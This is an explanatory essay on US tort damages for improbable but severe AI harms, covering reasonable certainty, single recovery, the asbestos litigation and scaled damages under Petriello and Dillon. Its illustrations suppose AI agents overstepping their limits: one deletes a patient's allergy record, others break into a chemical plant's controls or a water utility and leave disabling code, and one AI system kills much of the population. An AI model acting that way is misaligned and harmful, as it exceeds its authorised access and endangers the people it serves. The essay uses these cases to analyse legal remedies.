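# Recovering Damages for Improbable but Severe AI Harms Under the Reasonable-Certainty Rule

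## How courts treat future losses, and three ways an AI harm can reach them

American tort law lets people injured by someone else's carelessness sue for money to cover future losses as well as past ones. A worker who loses a hand can claim the wages he would have earned over the next thirty years, and a patient whose surgeon cut the wrong duct can claim the cost of operations she may need later. Nobody can be certain what losses will follow an injury, so courts need a standard for how likely a loss must be before the defendant has to pay for it. Most American courts require "reasonable certainty", which they usually read as a chance above 50%.

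Judges developed the reasonable-certainty standard for personal injuries and broken business deals. It fits AI badly because several of the AI harms people fear most are unlikely, very large and hard to put odds on. A small chance of a very large loss is usually called a tail risk. On the common reading of the standard, a person who faces one may be unable to recover any damages, even if they could lose a great deal.

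### Negligence and the single award

Most suits over accidents are negligence suits, in which the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes. Duty is seldom the obstacle. Tort Report (2009) describes a dispute over badly secured recreational equipment in which the Iowa Supreme Court adopted the position that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. The court took the wording from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute, a private body, writes mainly for judges, who often follow it but do not have to. Under the Restatement's test for causation, which Open Casebook's *Causation* reprints, conduct is a factual cause of harm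 when the harm would not have occurred without it.

The plaintiff has to prove these things by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. If a jury thinks it 55% likely that a faulty heater started a fire, it treats that as proven and the homeowner collects the whole loss, but at 45% the homeowner collects nothing.

A winning plaintiff ordinarily receives compensatory damages. These are meant to restore the injured party, as nearly as money can, to the position they held before the injury, according to the IADC's *DCJ Damages Compendium South Carolina*, a guide for defense lawyers. Punitive damages, which Open Casebook lists separately, are additional money awarded to punish the defendant.

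Under the single-recovery rule, a plaintiff gets one lawsuit and one sum for all past and future losses from a wrong. A plaintiff who wins damages for a broken leg this year cannot return to court in five years if arthritis sets in. In *Pearson v. Bridges* (1999), a surgical malpractice case, the South Carolina Court of Appeals described trial as the claimant's only day in court. Courts therefore have to predict future losses, whereas a health insurer can wait and pay bills as they arise.

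### Whether a loss will happen, and how large it is

Judges use the phrase "reasonable certainty" when deciding both whether a loss will happen and how large it is. One can be certain when the other is not. A patient may be sure to need surgery whose price nobody can estimate to within $50,000, or may have an exact quotation for a procedure with a one-in-four chance of being necessary.

Courts have traditionally been strict about whether a future loss will happen. Under the all-or-nothing rule, as stated in the D.C. Circuit's *Wilson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982), a plaintiff recovers full compensation if the chance of the loss is above 50% and nothing otherwise. Courts are more lenient about the amount of the loss.

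A recent Arizona case shows the two jobs in sequence. Roy McAlister, who had patented clean-fuel technology, accused the law firm Loeb & Loeb of filing paperwork that clouded his patents and scared off companies that wanted to license them. In *McAlister v. Loeb* (2025), the Arizona Supreme Court first asked whether the lost deal had been reasonably certain to occur, which for a negotiation meant that the parties had agreed on the material terms. One would-be licensee had talked of $5 million up front but admitted under questioning that the two sides "didn't sign off on a number." The claim failed at this first step, so the court never reached the amount of damages.

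If McAlister had got past that point, he would have faced a more lenient standard. Arizona courts resolve doubts about the extent of a loss against the wrongdoer, though the plaintiff must still offer some reasonable basis for the figure. Even this standard is stricter when there is no track record. The justices also drew on a comment to section 912 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a new and untried enterprise needs more specific evidence of its probable profits than an established business does.

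McAlister's expert knew that the deals might have collapsed and tried to allow for it by applying a discount rate to each stream of revenue, which still produced a figure of more than $100 million. This is close to asking a court to award damages for a chance. The trial judge excluded the testimony, partly because the expert had ignored some of the venture's expenses and partly because the method would have produced lost profits for any new business that could show any revenue. On this view, a plaintiff suing over a remote danger cannot resolve doubt about whether a loss would occur by claiming a smaller amount.

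The latest attempt to clarify the vocabulary is the remedies volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which the institute's members approved in May 2026. The institute first drafted section 5 in 2022 under the heading "Reasonable Certainty." Members discussed that draft at their annual meeting, and the institute postponed the vote until the drafters could revise it. The version that members approved in 2023 is headed "Fact of Damage (Preponderance of the Evidence) and Amount of Damages (Reasonable Certainty)." Kenneth Simons, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, explains this division in a footnote to *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* (2023), where he writes that the plaintiff must prove the fact of damage by a preponderance but need not prove the specific dollar amount to that standard.

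The older cases apply "reasonably certain" to whether a loss will happen, while Section 5 applies it to the size of the loss and uses the ordinary more-likely-than-not test for the fact of damage.

Recovery for a small future risk can then depend on how the court classifies it. Suppose an AI system that sets drug doses makes an error that scars a patient's kidneys, and doctors put the chance of later kidney failure at 10%. If the court treats kidney failure as a separate damage, the patient must show that it is more likely than not, which is impossible at 10%. If the court treats it as part of the size of the existing injury, the damages calculation can include the 10% chance.

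Simons takes the second view and argues that courts already work this way. They use life-expectancy tables, even though a person with a life expectancy of 30 years is unlikely to live exactly 30. They also let defendants benefit from small probabilities. If a careless driver kills a pedestrian who had a cancer with a 30% chance of killing her, the jury should reduce the award to reflect that chance.

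Simons calls courts "united" in using future probabilities to value damages. That seems too strong for later disease, where Simons writes only that many courts allow it. The life table also gives weaker support than it seems to, because the dead pedestrian has certainly lost some years, while the patient's kidneys may never fail. The cancer example is harder to answer, because a defendant pays less if the victim had a 30% chance of dying early anyway, yet under the all-or-nothing rule a living victim gets nothing for a 30% chance of dying early.

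### "Reasonably certain" in South Carolina

States use different terms even for the standard for proving that a loss will happen, and those terms do not always mean the same probability. Judge Anderson, dissenting in the 1999 South Carolina case, surveyed the standards and found that some courts used "medical probability," others used "reasonable probability" or "more probable than not," and some admitted evidence of a mere possibility.

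The case is a good test because the odds were on the record. In 1992, Dr. Tommy Bridges mistakenly cut Belinda Pearson's common bile duct while removing her gallbladder. Scar tissue kept narrowing the duct, and surgeons had to keep reopening it. At trial, her doctor described four possible outcomes. She would certainly need monitoring for life, at $9,474. The duct had a 25 to 30% chance of narrowing again and needing a $20,108 procedure. If that failed, she would need surgery costing $38,684, and if the surgery failed too, a liver transplant costing $237,128. Nobody disputed that the surgeon's error would be to blame for any of this, so the only question was whether it would happen.

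Bridges argued that the jury should never have heard about anything but the monitoring, since nothing else was "most probable." The South Carolina Court of Appeals disagreed. It placed reasonable certainty above speculation and conjecture but below the "most probable" standard that applies to causation. Read literally, that would let a plaintiff recover for a future loss with a chance below one half. Anderson called the approach "judicial lotto" and wanted to know where it would stop: if 20% was good enough, what about 5%? (For the AI harms that worry people most, 5% would be a high estimate.)

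The 1999 definition is not safe to rely on, however. In *Pearson v. Bridges* (2001), the South Carolina Supreme Court upheld the result but rejected the reasoning, saying the lower court had confused admissibility with proof. The bar for admitting evidence of a possible future cost is low, and odds of 30% or less affect the weight the jury gives the evidence, not whether it is admitted. "Reasonably certain" is the standard of proof, which the jury applies after hearing the evidence.

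The justices did not attach a percentage to "reasonably certain." If the phrase meant "above 50%" in South Carolina, no jury could properly have awarded damages for a procedure with a 30% chance, yet the justices described that as a question for the jury. Nobody had asked them whether the evidence was strong enough to support such an award, so they did not decide that point. The model jury charge in the South Carolina Bar's *§ 13-11 Damages* (2016) cites the 2001 decision and uses the phrase "reasonably certain to occur," also without a percentage.

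The verdict doesn't help either, because the jury awarded $755,000 as a single sum. About $198,000 of it matched uncontested expenses. The rest may have been for pain, or for lost enjoyment of life, or partly for a liver transplant that her own doctor thought the least likely of the four outcomes. The South Carolina Supreme Court admitted there was no way to tell. Anderson's worry has some force here, because a jury that hears small odds and returns a single number may have reduced the award to reflect the odds, awarded the loss in full, or ignored it.

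### Three ways an AI harm can reach a court

A plaintiff can sue over an improbable AI harm that has already happened, over the risk of further harm after an initial injury, or over a risk that has not yet caused any injury. The reasonable-certainty rule has a very different role in each case.

When a harm has already happened, its earlier improbability does not defeat the claim, because courts assess causation after the fact. For example, an AI agent that a hospital uses to tidy its files might delete a patient's allergy record, and the patient might then die of a reaction to a common drug. Everyone might have put the odds of this at one in a million beforehand. When the cause is uncertain, Simons's method is to divide the risk that the defendant added by the total risk. If the chance of a fatal reaction was 1 in 100,000 with the record intact and 1 in 10,000 without it, the chance that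 the deletion caused the death is nine in ten, and the family has met the preponderance test.

The harm's low probability can still help the defendant on breach, since a company may argue that no reasonable developer would have guarded against something so unlikely. If the ratio is below one half, the family would need something like the loss-of-chance doctrine, under which most courts that have faced the question in medical cases award partial damages when negligence reduced a patient's odds. The reasonable-certainty rule has little bearing on these questions because it applies only to losses that follow from the injury, such as the wages the patient would have earned.

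The patient with scarred kidneys, by contrast, has a present injury, meaning harm already suffered at the time of suit, so the negligence claim stands. The patient also faces a further loss that will probably never come, but the single-recovery rule requires the court to deal with it now. The reasonable-certainty rule governs this situation. In an all-or-nothing state, the patient recovers for the scarring and gets nothing for the 10% chance of further loss. Courts in Connecticut and Illinois have instead allowed scaled damages, which equal the value of the possible loss multiplied by its chance of occurring.

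Other people face only a risk of harm. If an AI agent gets into a chemical plant's control system and leaves without changing anything, the families downwind have had a near miss, an event that did little or no damage but could have caused a disaster. They may still be in danger if the agent could do it again. Their claim usually fails before a court considers reasonable certainty, because they have no present injury. Schwartz and Appel (2024) quote the Illinois Supreme Court's 2020 explanation that requiring a present injury gives judges and juries a workable standard, keeps trivial claims off the docket, and limits the threat of unpredictable liability. Simons asks whether a pedestrian whom a careless driver narrowly misses should collect a share of the damages for a death that did not happen, and finds the implications of saying yes "quite radical." Even a very high probability of future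 harm would not obviously save the families' claim, because they would still have no present injury.

### Expected loss, and risks that strike everyone at once

Scaled damages are based on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance. With Pearson's figures rounded, a 25% chance of a $20,000 procedure is an expected loss of 0.25 × $20,000, or $5,000. A court that scaled her damages would award $5,000, while an all-or-nothing court would award nothing. If the chance rose to 51%, the all-or-nothing court would award the full $20,000.

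The $5,000 is never the right amount for Pearson herself, who will need either the whole $20,000 or none of it. The case for it is that the errors cancel out over many patients. Simons works through an example in which a doctor makes the same mistake with 100 people and 15 of them die because of it, each death carrying damages of $1 million. The harm is $15 million. If all 100 collect 15% of $1 million, the doctor pays $15 million, exactly the harm done, although no single patient gets the correct sum. (Simons would rather pay only the families of those who died, once the deaths have occurred.)

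This works when the risks are separate, so that harm to one person doesn't make harm to another more or less likely. Some AI harms are like that. If a medical chatbot has a million users, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer and acting on it, about 100 people will be harmed. If the risks are separate, the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130, so the company can budget for it.

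Suppose an AI system runs a regional power grid and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that cuts off a million households for weeks. Each household faces the same odds as each chatbot user, and the expected number of victims is again 100, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. This is a shared-cause risk, so the losses do not average out across households. If courts scaled damages by the probability of harm and every household sued today, the company would pay one ten-thousandth of the possible loss. If the grid then failed, the single-recovery rule would bar the households from recovering the rest. If courts instead made everyone wait, the company would owe nothing until the grid failed. It would then owe the full loss and would probably be judgment-proof, without the assets or insurance to pay.

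The evidence also differs. Simons would allow partial damages for uncertain causes only where reliable statistics exist, and would let courts refuse them where very small percentages rest on poor data. Researchers can count a chatbot's dangerous answers, but the 1 in 10,000 figure for grid failures has to come from a model or an expert's judgment because those failures have not happened. A judge may treat that figure much as the Arizona trial court treated McAlister's discount rates.

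## Asbestos workers at risk of cancer: the more-likely-than-not rule

American judges worked out much of the law on uncertain future injuries in suits over asbestos, a mineral fiber used to insulate buildings and ships. People who inhale it can develop asbestosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, and some later develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes around the lungs and other organs. Like the patient whose kidneys were scarred by an AI dosing error, a worker with asbestosis has a present injury and may later suffer something far worse. Unlike anyone estimating the risk of a grid failure, his doctors can look up what happened to earlier workers.

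### Henry Wilson's two diseases

Henry Wilson handled insulation on building sites around Washington, D.C., from 1941. In February 1973 his union x-rayed its members and he learned that he had mild asbestosis. He claimed workers' compensation and moved to a job with little asbestos, but he did not sue. Five years later doctors found mesothelioma, and he died in May 1978. One day before the first anniversary of his death, his widow, Blannie, sued fourteen companies, including Johns-Manville, long the country's largest asbestos supplier.

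The District's statute of limitations gave plaintiffs three years to sue. Johns-Manville argued that Wilson had only one claim, covering everything that asbestos might do to him, and that it had expired in 1976. The trial judge dismissed the suit but told the lawyers that if a higher court reversed him, "I certainly won't be unhappy."

The D.C. Circuit reversed him. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, held that the time limit for suing over a separate and distinct disease starts only when that disease appears. This is the separate-disease rule. Blannie Wilson could sue over the mesothelioma, though it was too late to sue over the asbestosis.

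Ginsburg's reasoning started from the all-or-nothing rule. Under that rule, Wilson would have recovered nothing for cancer if he had sued in 1973, as Johns-Manville said he should have. One study had found that 15% of people with asbestosis later developed mesothelioma in the chest and 12% in the abdomen, and even added together, those figures are far short of 50%. On the company's theory, it was too late to sue for cancer by 1978, so he could have won those damages only if the cancer had appeared while a 1973 lawsuit was still going on.

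Johns-Manville had conceded that mesothelioma is not a complication of asbestosis, so the court did not have to decide how different two conditions must be. It also left open whether the single-recovery rule would have barred the later suit if Wilson had sued over his asbestosis in 1973 and won.

### Jackson's odds and Mauro's

James Leroy Jackson, a Mississippi shipyard worker, had asbestosis but not cancer, and he wanted damages immediately for the cancer he might develop. Johns-Manville, reversing the position it had taken against the Wilsons, argued that cancer was a separate injury and that Jackson should return to court if he developed it.

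Jackson's medical evidence was unusually strong. One doctor testified that between 40% and 60% of people with asbestosis and heavy past exposure die of lung cancer. Another put the range at 50% to 60%, and a third said that Jackson himself was more likely than not to develop a cancer caused by asbestos. The jury awarded him $391,500 in compensatory damages and $625,000 in punitive damages. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict en banc (before the full court rather than the usual three judges).

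Judge Randall (1986), in *Jackson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*, reasoned that once asbestos had done Jackson any harm, he could recover for all its probable consequences. Mississippi's courts had allowed a car-accident victim with a bruised knee to recover for the arthritis that would probably follow, and Randall saw no difference in principle. In return, Jackson gave up any second award if he developed cancer. Randall also doubted that Jackson could safely wait to sue over cancer, because it was unclear whether Mississippi would allow a second suit from someone who had already sued over asbestosis.

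Roger Mauro had a milder condition and weaker evidence. He was a plumber and steamfitter at a state psychiatric hospital in New Jersey. In 1981, the state health department tested him and his co-workers. His lungs worked normally, but both chest walls had thickened and his diaphragm had calcified. He was frightened of cancer, which had killed his mother. At trial, his own expert said there was a high probability that he was at increased risk, but added, "I certainly can't predict he's going to get cancer."

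Mauro's lawyer had studies showing that 20% to 43% of people with asbestos-related disease eventually die of cancer. The trial judge excluded the studies because the expert's report had not mentioned them, and told the jury to award nothing for the risk of cancer. The jury could still compensate Mauro for his present condition, his fear of cancer and the cost of regular check-ups. It awarded him $7,500.

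The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld that result by five votes to one. In *Mauro v. Raymark Industries, Inc.*, Justice Stein (1989) wrote that a plaintiff must show that a future disease is reasonably probable before a jury can award damages for it. Judge Stapleton (1986) had predicted this rule in *Herber v. Johns-Manville Corporation*, where a pipefitter sued under New Jersey law. He refused the pipefitter damages scaled to his risk of cancer but allowed claims for check-ups and fear.

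Jackson was sicker than Mauro, and his risk was probably higher. But the 40% to 60% range straddles the legal threshold, so which doctor the jury believed could decide whether he got full damages for cancer or none. In 1984 a federal judge in New Jersey, faced with reports of a 40% to 45% chance of cancer, doubted that anyone could separate a "reasonable probability" from a "greatly increased probability" and let the jury hear the evidence. Stein cited that ruling as one of a few exceptions. Courts elsewhere almost uniformly required proof that the disease was probable.

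The rule produces large errors both above and below the 50% threshold. Suppose 100 workers each have a 55% chance of a cancer for which a court would award $1 million. If all of them sue and prove that chance, the companies pay $100 million for about $55 million of harm. If the chance is 45%, the companies pay nothing for about $45 million of harm. Scaling damages to the probability of cancer would make both totals roughly match the harm, but New Jersey kept the threshold and relied on a second lawsuit to help the people below it.

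### The case for waiting

If the workers with a 45% chance wait, and can sue when they fall ill, the companies will pay for the cancers that actually occur. Nobody collects for a disease he never gets, and nobody who gets it has to accept 45% of his losses. Stein argued that paying for diseases that never arrive would raise insurance premiums and the price of products. (A New Jersey worker with a 55% chance could still collect in full at once, so some windfalls would remain.)

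Ginsburg pointed out that with slow diseases, the proof of illness, cause and loss tends to accumulate over time, even though statutes of limitations exist partly because memories fade and documents disappear. In 1973 a court would have had to guess whether Wilson would get cancer. After his death, an autopsy found more than 1,100 asbestos bodies, the traces that inhaled fibers leave, in five grams of tissue from each lung, compared with fewer than 100 in people with no known exposure.

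Waiting also avoids lawsuits that may never be needed. Someone with mild asbestosis might be content with workers' compensation. If he has to sue now or lose any later claim for cancer, he will sue, and Ginsburg thought his lawyer might then drag out the case to see whether cancer developed. Courts already had about 16,000 asbestos cases pending in 1982.

Chief Judge Clark, who dissented in Jackson's case with four colleagues, objected that the companies had finite resources and that future claimants deserved a share of them. If the companies spend heavily on people who may never get cancer, they may have less left for the people who do. Randall answered that the companies had offered the jury no evidence of financial trouble. The only figures at trial came from Jackson's side, which produced annual reports showing that Johns-Manville had a net worth of more than $2.3 billion in 1980.

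New Jersey's approach of making plaintiffs wait was also more generous than simply refusing to pay, because the state's highest court had ruled in 1987 that neither the statute of limitations nor its version of the single-recovery rule would stop victims of toxic exposure from suing when a later disease appeared. This ruling closed the gap the D.C. Circuit had left open. Mauro could collect for fear and check-ups in 1989 and still sue over cancer if he developed it in 2009.

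### What a plaintiff can lose by waiting

Stein admitted that this solution was imperfect, mainly because cause might be harder to prove years later. Justice Handler, the only dissenter, thought it would often be worthless. By the time of a second suit, witnesses would be dead and records gone. Mauro could prove in 1989 that asbestos had thickened the lining of his lungs, but if he developed lung cancer twenty years later, the companies would blame his genes or something else in his environment. A second jury would also have to separate the new losses from those he had already been paid for.

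Handler regarded the risk as a present injury. A man in Mauro's position might pay more for insurance or have to avoid certain jobs. Handler also found it odd to make the companies pay for twice-yearly cancer examinations while treating the cancer risk as too speculative to count. He would have let Mauro recover for the risk immediately and then barred any later suit. That would have solved the problem of lost evidence, but the jury would have had to value a risk that Mauro's expert had never quantified.

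Waiting to sue also fails when the deadline passes first. In 1981, New York's highest court still started the limitations period at exposure, although asbestosis takes 10 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma can take longer. Pennsylvania's courts in the 1980s started a single limitations period at the first asbestos-related injury, so a worker who waited for cancer could lose his claim. The courts therefore let him present evidence of future disease in his first suit.

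Siegel and Salvesen (1987), in *Sterling v. Velsicol*, proposed letting each plaintiff choose between suing now for the increased risk and suing later for the cancer. This would help someone who expects the evidence to disappear or the defendant to fail. It could also make the defendant more likely to fail, because if many people at risk doubted that it would survive, each would have a reason to sue before the others, much as depositors rush to withdraw their savings from a shaky bank.

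### Johns-Manville runs out of money

The company, by then renamed Manville, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, the year of the Wilson decision, though its current business was still profitable. In *Manville*, an article written that autumn, the University of Chicago law professor Richard Epstein reported that the company faced about 16,500 asbestos claims, with 500 more arriving each month at a cost of over $40,000 apiece. He put the expected cost of all present and future claims at more than $2 billion. The company's net worth, leaving the claims aside, was just over $1 billion, less than half the figure that Jackson's jury had seen for 1980.

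The filing froze every lawsuit against Manville, including Blannie Wilson's. It also weakened the company's argument against Jackson. Randall noticed that Johns-Manville was predicting its own financial ruin while asking a man who would probably get cancer to wait for his money. If the prediction was right, the company might have nothing left to pay him.

Epstein blamed the delay between exposure and disease, which was at least twenty years and often thirty or forty. Companies that sold asbestos in the 1930s and 1940s set their prices without allowing for lawsuits in the 1970s. He argued that they would have sold less and built up reserves if they had foreseen those suits, but he believed they could not have known. Jackson's jury had reason to think otherwise, because it had seen a letter in which the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, another supplier, told Johns-Manville's legal director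 that "the less said about asbestos the better off we are." Either way, the companies had not set aside enough money when the workers fell ill.

In 1988 the bankruptcy plan created the Manville Trust, a fund to pay asbestos victims, with about $2.2 billion. In *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, Mark Lederer (2005), the trust's chief financial officer, described to a Senate committee what happened next. The planners had expected between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over the trust's life and hoped to pay them all in full, but more than 100,000 arrived in the first year. In 1990 a court found that the trust could not pay everyone, and until 1995 it paid only people in urgent medical or financial need. It then paid 10% of the value of each claim, and cut that to 5% in 2001. At 5%, a mesothelioma victim whose claim the trust valued at $350,000 received $17,500.

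By September 2005 the trust had received over 690,000 claims. Some of the forecasting error was avoidable. In 1983 the forecaster Alexander Walker gave a central estimate of 45,000 claims by 2009, but warned that the number could pass 600,000 if many people with only slight x-ray changes filed. About 573,000 non-cancer claims arrived. Lederer concluded that forecasters should give more weight to outcomes that look extreme.

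Those numbers support Clark's worry about the sick, since most of the people drawing on the trust did not have cancer, although their claims were generally worth less. They also support Randall's worry about delay, since a worker who followed the advice to wait and developed mesothelioma in 2002 would have kept his legal claim but received about a twentieth of the value the trust assigned to it.

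Manville was one of many such cases. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted 60 asbestos trusts set up since 1988, with about $37 billion in total assets. Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims, says the Manville Trust had paid over $5 billion to more than a million claimants as of 2026, or an average of roughly $5,000 each.

### Would waiting work for a severe AI harm?

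Waiting to sue over a later injury protects a plaintiff only if the law treats that injury as distinct, its cause can still be traced, the defendant can pay, and the courts are working. Mesothelioma met most of these conditions, but an AI harm might meet none.

The patient with scarred kidneys would have trouble showing a distinct injury. Kidney failure would be a worsening of the damage the AI system has already done, whereas mesothelioma is a different disease from asbestosis. The single-recovery rule may therefore prevent a second suit if the kidneys fail. In addition, Stein's exception was for toxic exposure, and a dosing error by software may not qualify.

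The families near the chemical plant have not used up their one lawsuit, so they can sue without an exception if the AI agent returns and causes an explosion. The case is harder for people who have already recovered damages for a minor harm. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water utility and cuts off supplies for a day, and customers win small sums for the inconvenience. A year later, code the agent left behind disables the treatment plant, and some of them are poisoned. A court could treat the poisoning as a new injury or as a late consequence of the first break-in, and the asbestos cases do not settle which.

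The cause of an AI harm may be easier to trace than the cause of an asbestos worker's cancer. If an operator records every command its agent issues, the log could tie the agent to a particular valve at a particular second, which is better proof than fibers in a lung. But a company can delete its logs and retire the model long before the harm appears, whereas the fibers stayed in Wilson's body for years without anyone having to preserve them. The disaster could also destroy the records. If several companies' agents were in the same network, or if the agent ran on a model that anyone can download, the victims could have the same trouble proving cause that Handler foresaw for Mauro.

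Solvency is a more serious obstacle. Asbestos diseases appeared over decades, so the Manville Trust could invest its money while it waited. It started with $2.2 billion, had paid out $3.4 billion by September 2005, and still had about $1.7 billion. The maker of the medical chatbot might be able to do the same, since its victims would also come forward one at a time. The operator of a failed grid would face all its claims in the same week and might be unable to pay even the 5% that Manville's victims received.

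The asbestos cases also didn't raise the question of whether courts would survive the harm. Blannie Wilson was alive to sue, the autopsy report was on file, and the courts were operating. A blackout lasting several weeks would probably only postpone lawsuits. But if an AI system killed much of the population or brought down the government, few people would be left to sue and nobody could enforce a judgment, so a right to sue afterward would be worthless.

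## Petriello and Dillon: damages scaled to the chance of harm

New Jersey dealt with uncertain future losses by letting the plaintiff return to court later. In cases brought by two surgical patients who would have had no second chance to sue, the highest courts of Connecticut and Illinois instead made the defendant pay at once for the risk, in proportion to its size. In those states, the patient with scarred kidneys could recover something for a 10% chance of kidney failure.

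### Ann Petriello's risk of a blocked bowel

In April 1984 Ann Petriello was sixteen weeks pregnant when an ultrasound showed that the fetus had died. Her obstetrician, Roy Kalman, operated that afternoon. His suction device tore through the wall of her uterus and pulled part of her small intestine out through the hole. A general surgeon, Jose Flores, had to remove about a foot of intestine and join the ends. Petriello's expert later testified that Kalman had used too much force.

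Flores believed that adhesions had probably formed afterward. These bands of scar tissue can block the bowel, but he called the risk of a blockage remote. Petriello's expert, Phillip Sullivan, put the risk at 8 to 16% after consulting two studies. The trial judge told the jurors they could compensate her for the increased risk and for her fear of it.

Precedent supported her claim for fear. Connecticut had accepted since 1947 that a danger can cause real anxiety now even if it is too unlikely to support damages in its own right. Her claim for the risk itself was weaker. Kalman argued that a blockage was "purely speculation" and that damages were available only for losses that were reasonably probable, and the precedents supported him. In 1960 the Connecticut Supreme Court had held that a fifty-fifty chance of permanent injury could not support an award for permanent injury. In 1977 it had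 quoted with approval the line that "Speculation filtered through a jury is still speculation."

Justice Shea (1990), in *Petriello v. Kalman*, wrote for a unanimous court that overruled both decisions and two older ones. He objected first that treating a 51% chance as a certainty and a 49% chance as nothing compensates many people for losses that never happen and leaves many others uncompensated for losses that do. Academic critics had made this objection for years, and Judge Richard Posner had made a similar one in a 1983 dissent, arguing that it was wrong to let a wrongdoer off because the injury was likely, rather than certain, to shorten the victim's life.

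A New Jersey court defended the old rule in 1957, arguing that people must bear the risk of merely possible consequences because judges cannot do "reasonably efficient justice" by conjecture. That argument is about the quality of the evidence, so it has more force against a guess than against Sullivan's two studies.

The rule was harsher because Connecticut required Petriello to sue within three years of the operation, and the single-recovery rule barred her from suing again if her bowel became blocked in the tenth year. A defendant who had paid for a likely complication also could not get the money back if that complication later became impossible. Shea wrote that the legal system gave nobody a "second look" at damages.

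He avoided the reasonable-probability test by changing what Petriello had to prove. He treated her claim as one for a risk she already carried, which was part of the extent of her present injury. She therefore had to show that the surgery had more likely than not created that risk, but not that the blockage would more likely than not occur.

This is partly relabeling, because a risk of blockage has no value apart from the blockage. His comparison with life tables does more work. Juries already use those tables, and Shea saw no reason to trust jurors less with figures on how often a complication follows an injury. He also relied on section 912 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which asks a plaintiff to prove the extent of harm with as much certainty as the circumstances allow. (The Arizona justices who rejected McAlister's lost profits drew on a comment to the same section, so it can support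 a strict court as well as a lenient one.)

### The catheter in Diane Dillon's heart

In 1989 a surgeon in Illinois, Stephen Sener, put a 16-centimeter catheter into a vein in Diane Dillon's chest so that she could receive chemotherapy for breast cancer. When he took it out fifteen months later, he removed only seven centimeters, and neither of them realized that the rest was still inside her. Evanston Hospital x-rayed her chest that December and did not tell her of anything abnormal. A year later an x-ray at a different hospital showed that the missing nine centimeters had traveled to her heart. The tip had lodged in the heart wall and the rest of the fragment was floating free.

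Sener advised Dillon to leave the fragment in place because removing it might tear her heart, and all but one of the other doctors she consulted agreed. By the trial, the fragment had done her no further physical harm, although it made her anxious. The doctors who testified about infection estimated the risk at between near zero and 20%. They put the risk of an irregular heartbeat below 5%, called the risks of perforation and further movement small, and rated the risk of an embolism (a blocked blood vessel) as low to nonexistent.

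The jury awarded Dillon $3.5 million. Her pain and suffering accounted for $3 million, half of it for the past and half for the future, and the other $500,000 was for the added risk of later injuries. Before the Illinois Supreme Court in *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), Sener and the hospital argued that Illinois law did not allow damages for increased risk.

They had a good argument, because in 1909 the same court had called it "plainly unjust" to charge a defendant for results that might never follow. Lower courts in Illinois had since disagreed. One ruled in 1985 that a jury should consider a patient's chance of losing her foot, whether it was 1% or 99%. Another held in 1991 that a jury should not have heard about an asbestos worker's increased risk of cancer.

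A third decision, *Anderson v. Golden* (1996), supplied most of the reasoning the higher court adopted. John Golden removed a growth from Angela Anderson's shoulder and did not send it for testing. Two years later the growth came back as a cancer, and she needed more surgery. Her experts were ready to testify that the delay had raised the chance of another recurrence from 5% to between 30% and 40%, and the chance of the cancer spreading from 5% to 20%. The appeals court let her present those figures. It reasoned that the rule against speculative damages does not apply when the plaintiff can prove, to a reasonable degree of certainty, that the defendant caused the added risk.

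The Illinois Supreme Court agreed and abandoned its 1909 position. It repeated the Connecticut court's points about the 50% line and plaintiffs' inability to return to court for more damages later. It added that its own precedents were more than eighty years old and that doctors had since become much better at estimating the odds of future injury.

Dillon still lost the $500,000, at least temporarily. The judge had described this item to the jury only as the "increased risk of future injuries." The Illinois Supreme Court held that jurors also needed to hear that the risk must rest on evidence and that the award must reflect how likely the injury was. It left the $3 million in place and ordered a new trial on the $500,000 alone. As a guide, it quoted the model instruction that Connecticut had adopted after Petriello's case, under which jurors multiply the full compensation for the harm by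 "the proven probability that the harm in question will in fact occur."

Illinois was stricter here than Connecticut had been, since the instruction to Petriello's jury did not mention multiplication either. Chief Justice Harrison, dissenting on this point, thought the word "risk" was enough, because a dictionary definition of it included the amount at stake times the chance of losing it. He also pointed out, fairly, that the defense had turned down the trial judge's invitation to suggest better wording. But it is a lot to expect jurors to infer that calculation from the word "risk." Pearson's jury in South Carolina heard her odds without any formula, and nobody could tell afterward how it had used them.

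### What the formula pays

The Connecticut instruction comes down to one line:

scaled damages = chance of the loss × full damages if the loss were certain

Suppose a bowel blockage would cost Petriello $100,000 in surgery, lost wages and pain. She would receive $8,000 if her chance of a blockage were 8%, and $16,000 if it were 16%. An all-or-nothing court would award nothing for the blockage whichever study it believed.

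Dividing Dillon's award by the chance of harm gives a rough check on it. If the jury accepted the 20% figure for infection and multiplied the full loss by it, an award of $500,000 implies a full loss of $500,000 ÷ 0.20, or $2.5 million. That is believable for a serious heart infection, particularly from jurors who had watched an animation of one spreading to the brain. At 5%, the implied loss is $10 million, more than three times what the jury awarded for all her past and future pain. At 1%, it is $50 million. But Dillon faced several risks, and a jury can add them up. For example, 20% of $2 million for infection plus 5% of $2 million for an irregular heartbeat also comes to $500,000. The jurors may have done a calculation like this, or they may have picked a round number.

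Anderson's case shows why the formula should count only the risk the defendant added. Even with proper treatment she would have had a 5% chance of recurrence, and Golden should not pay for that. Read literally, the Connecticut instruction would make him pay for the whole 30 to 40%. Simons would subtract the background risk when the harm has not yet happened, which leaves 25 to 35 percentage points for recurrence and 15 for spread. A Louisiana court did this in 1995, after a late diagnosis had raised a living patient's risk of dying from cancer from 25% to 58%. It upheld an award that included 33% for the risk of death. Likewise, if the patient whom an AI system gave the wrong dose already had a 4% chance of kidney failure and now has a 10% chance, the company should pay for six points.

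The table applies both rules to a $100,000 loss, with no background risk.

| Chance of the loss | All-or-nothing award | Scaled award | Shortfall under scaling if the loss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | $100 | $99,900 |
| 1% | $0 | $1,000 | $99,000 |
| 8% | $0 | $8,000 | $92,000 |
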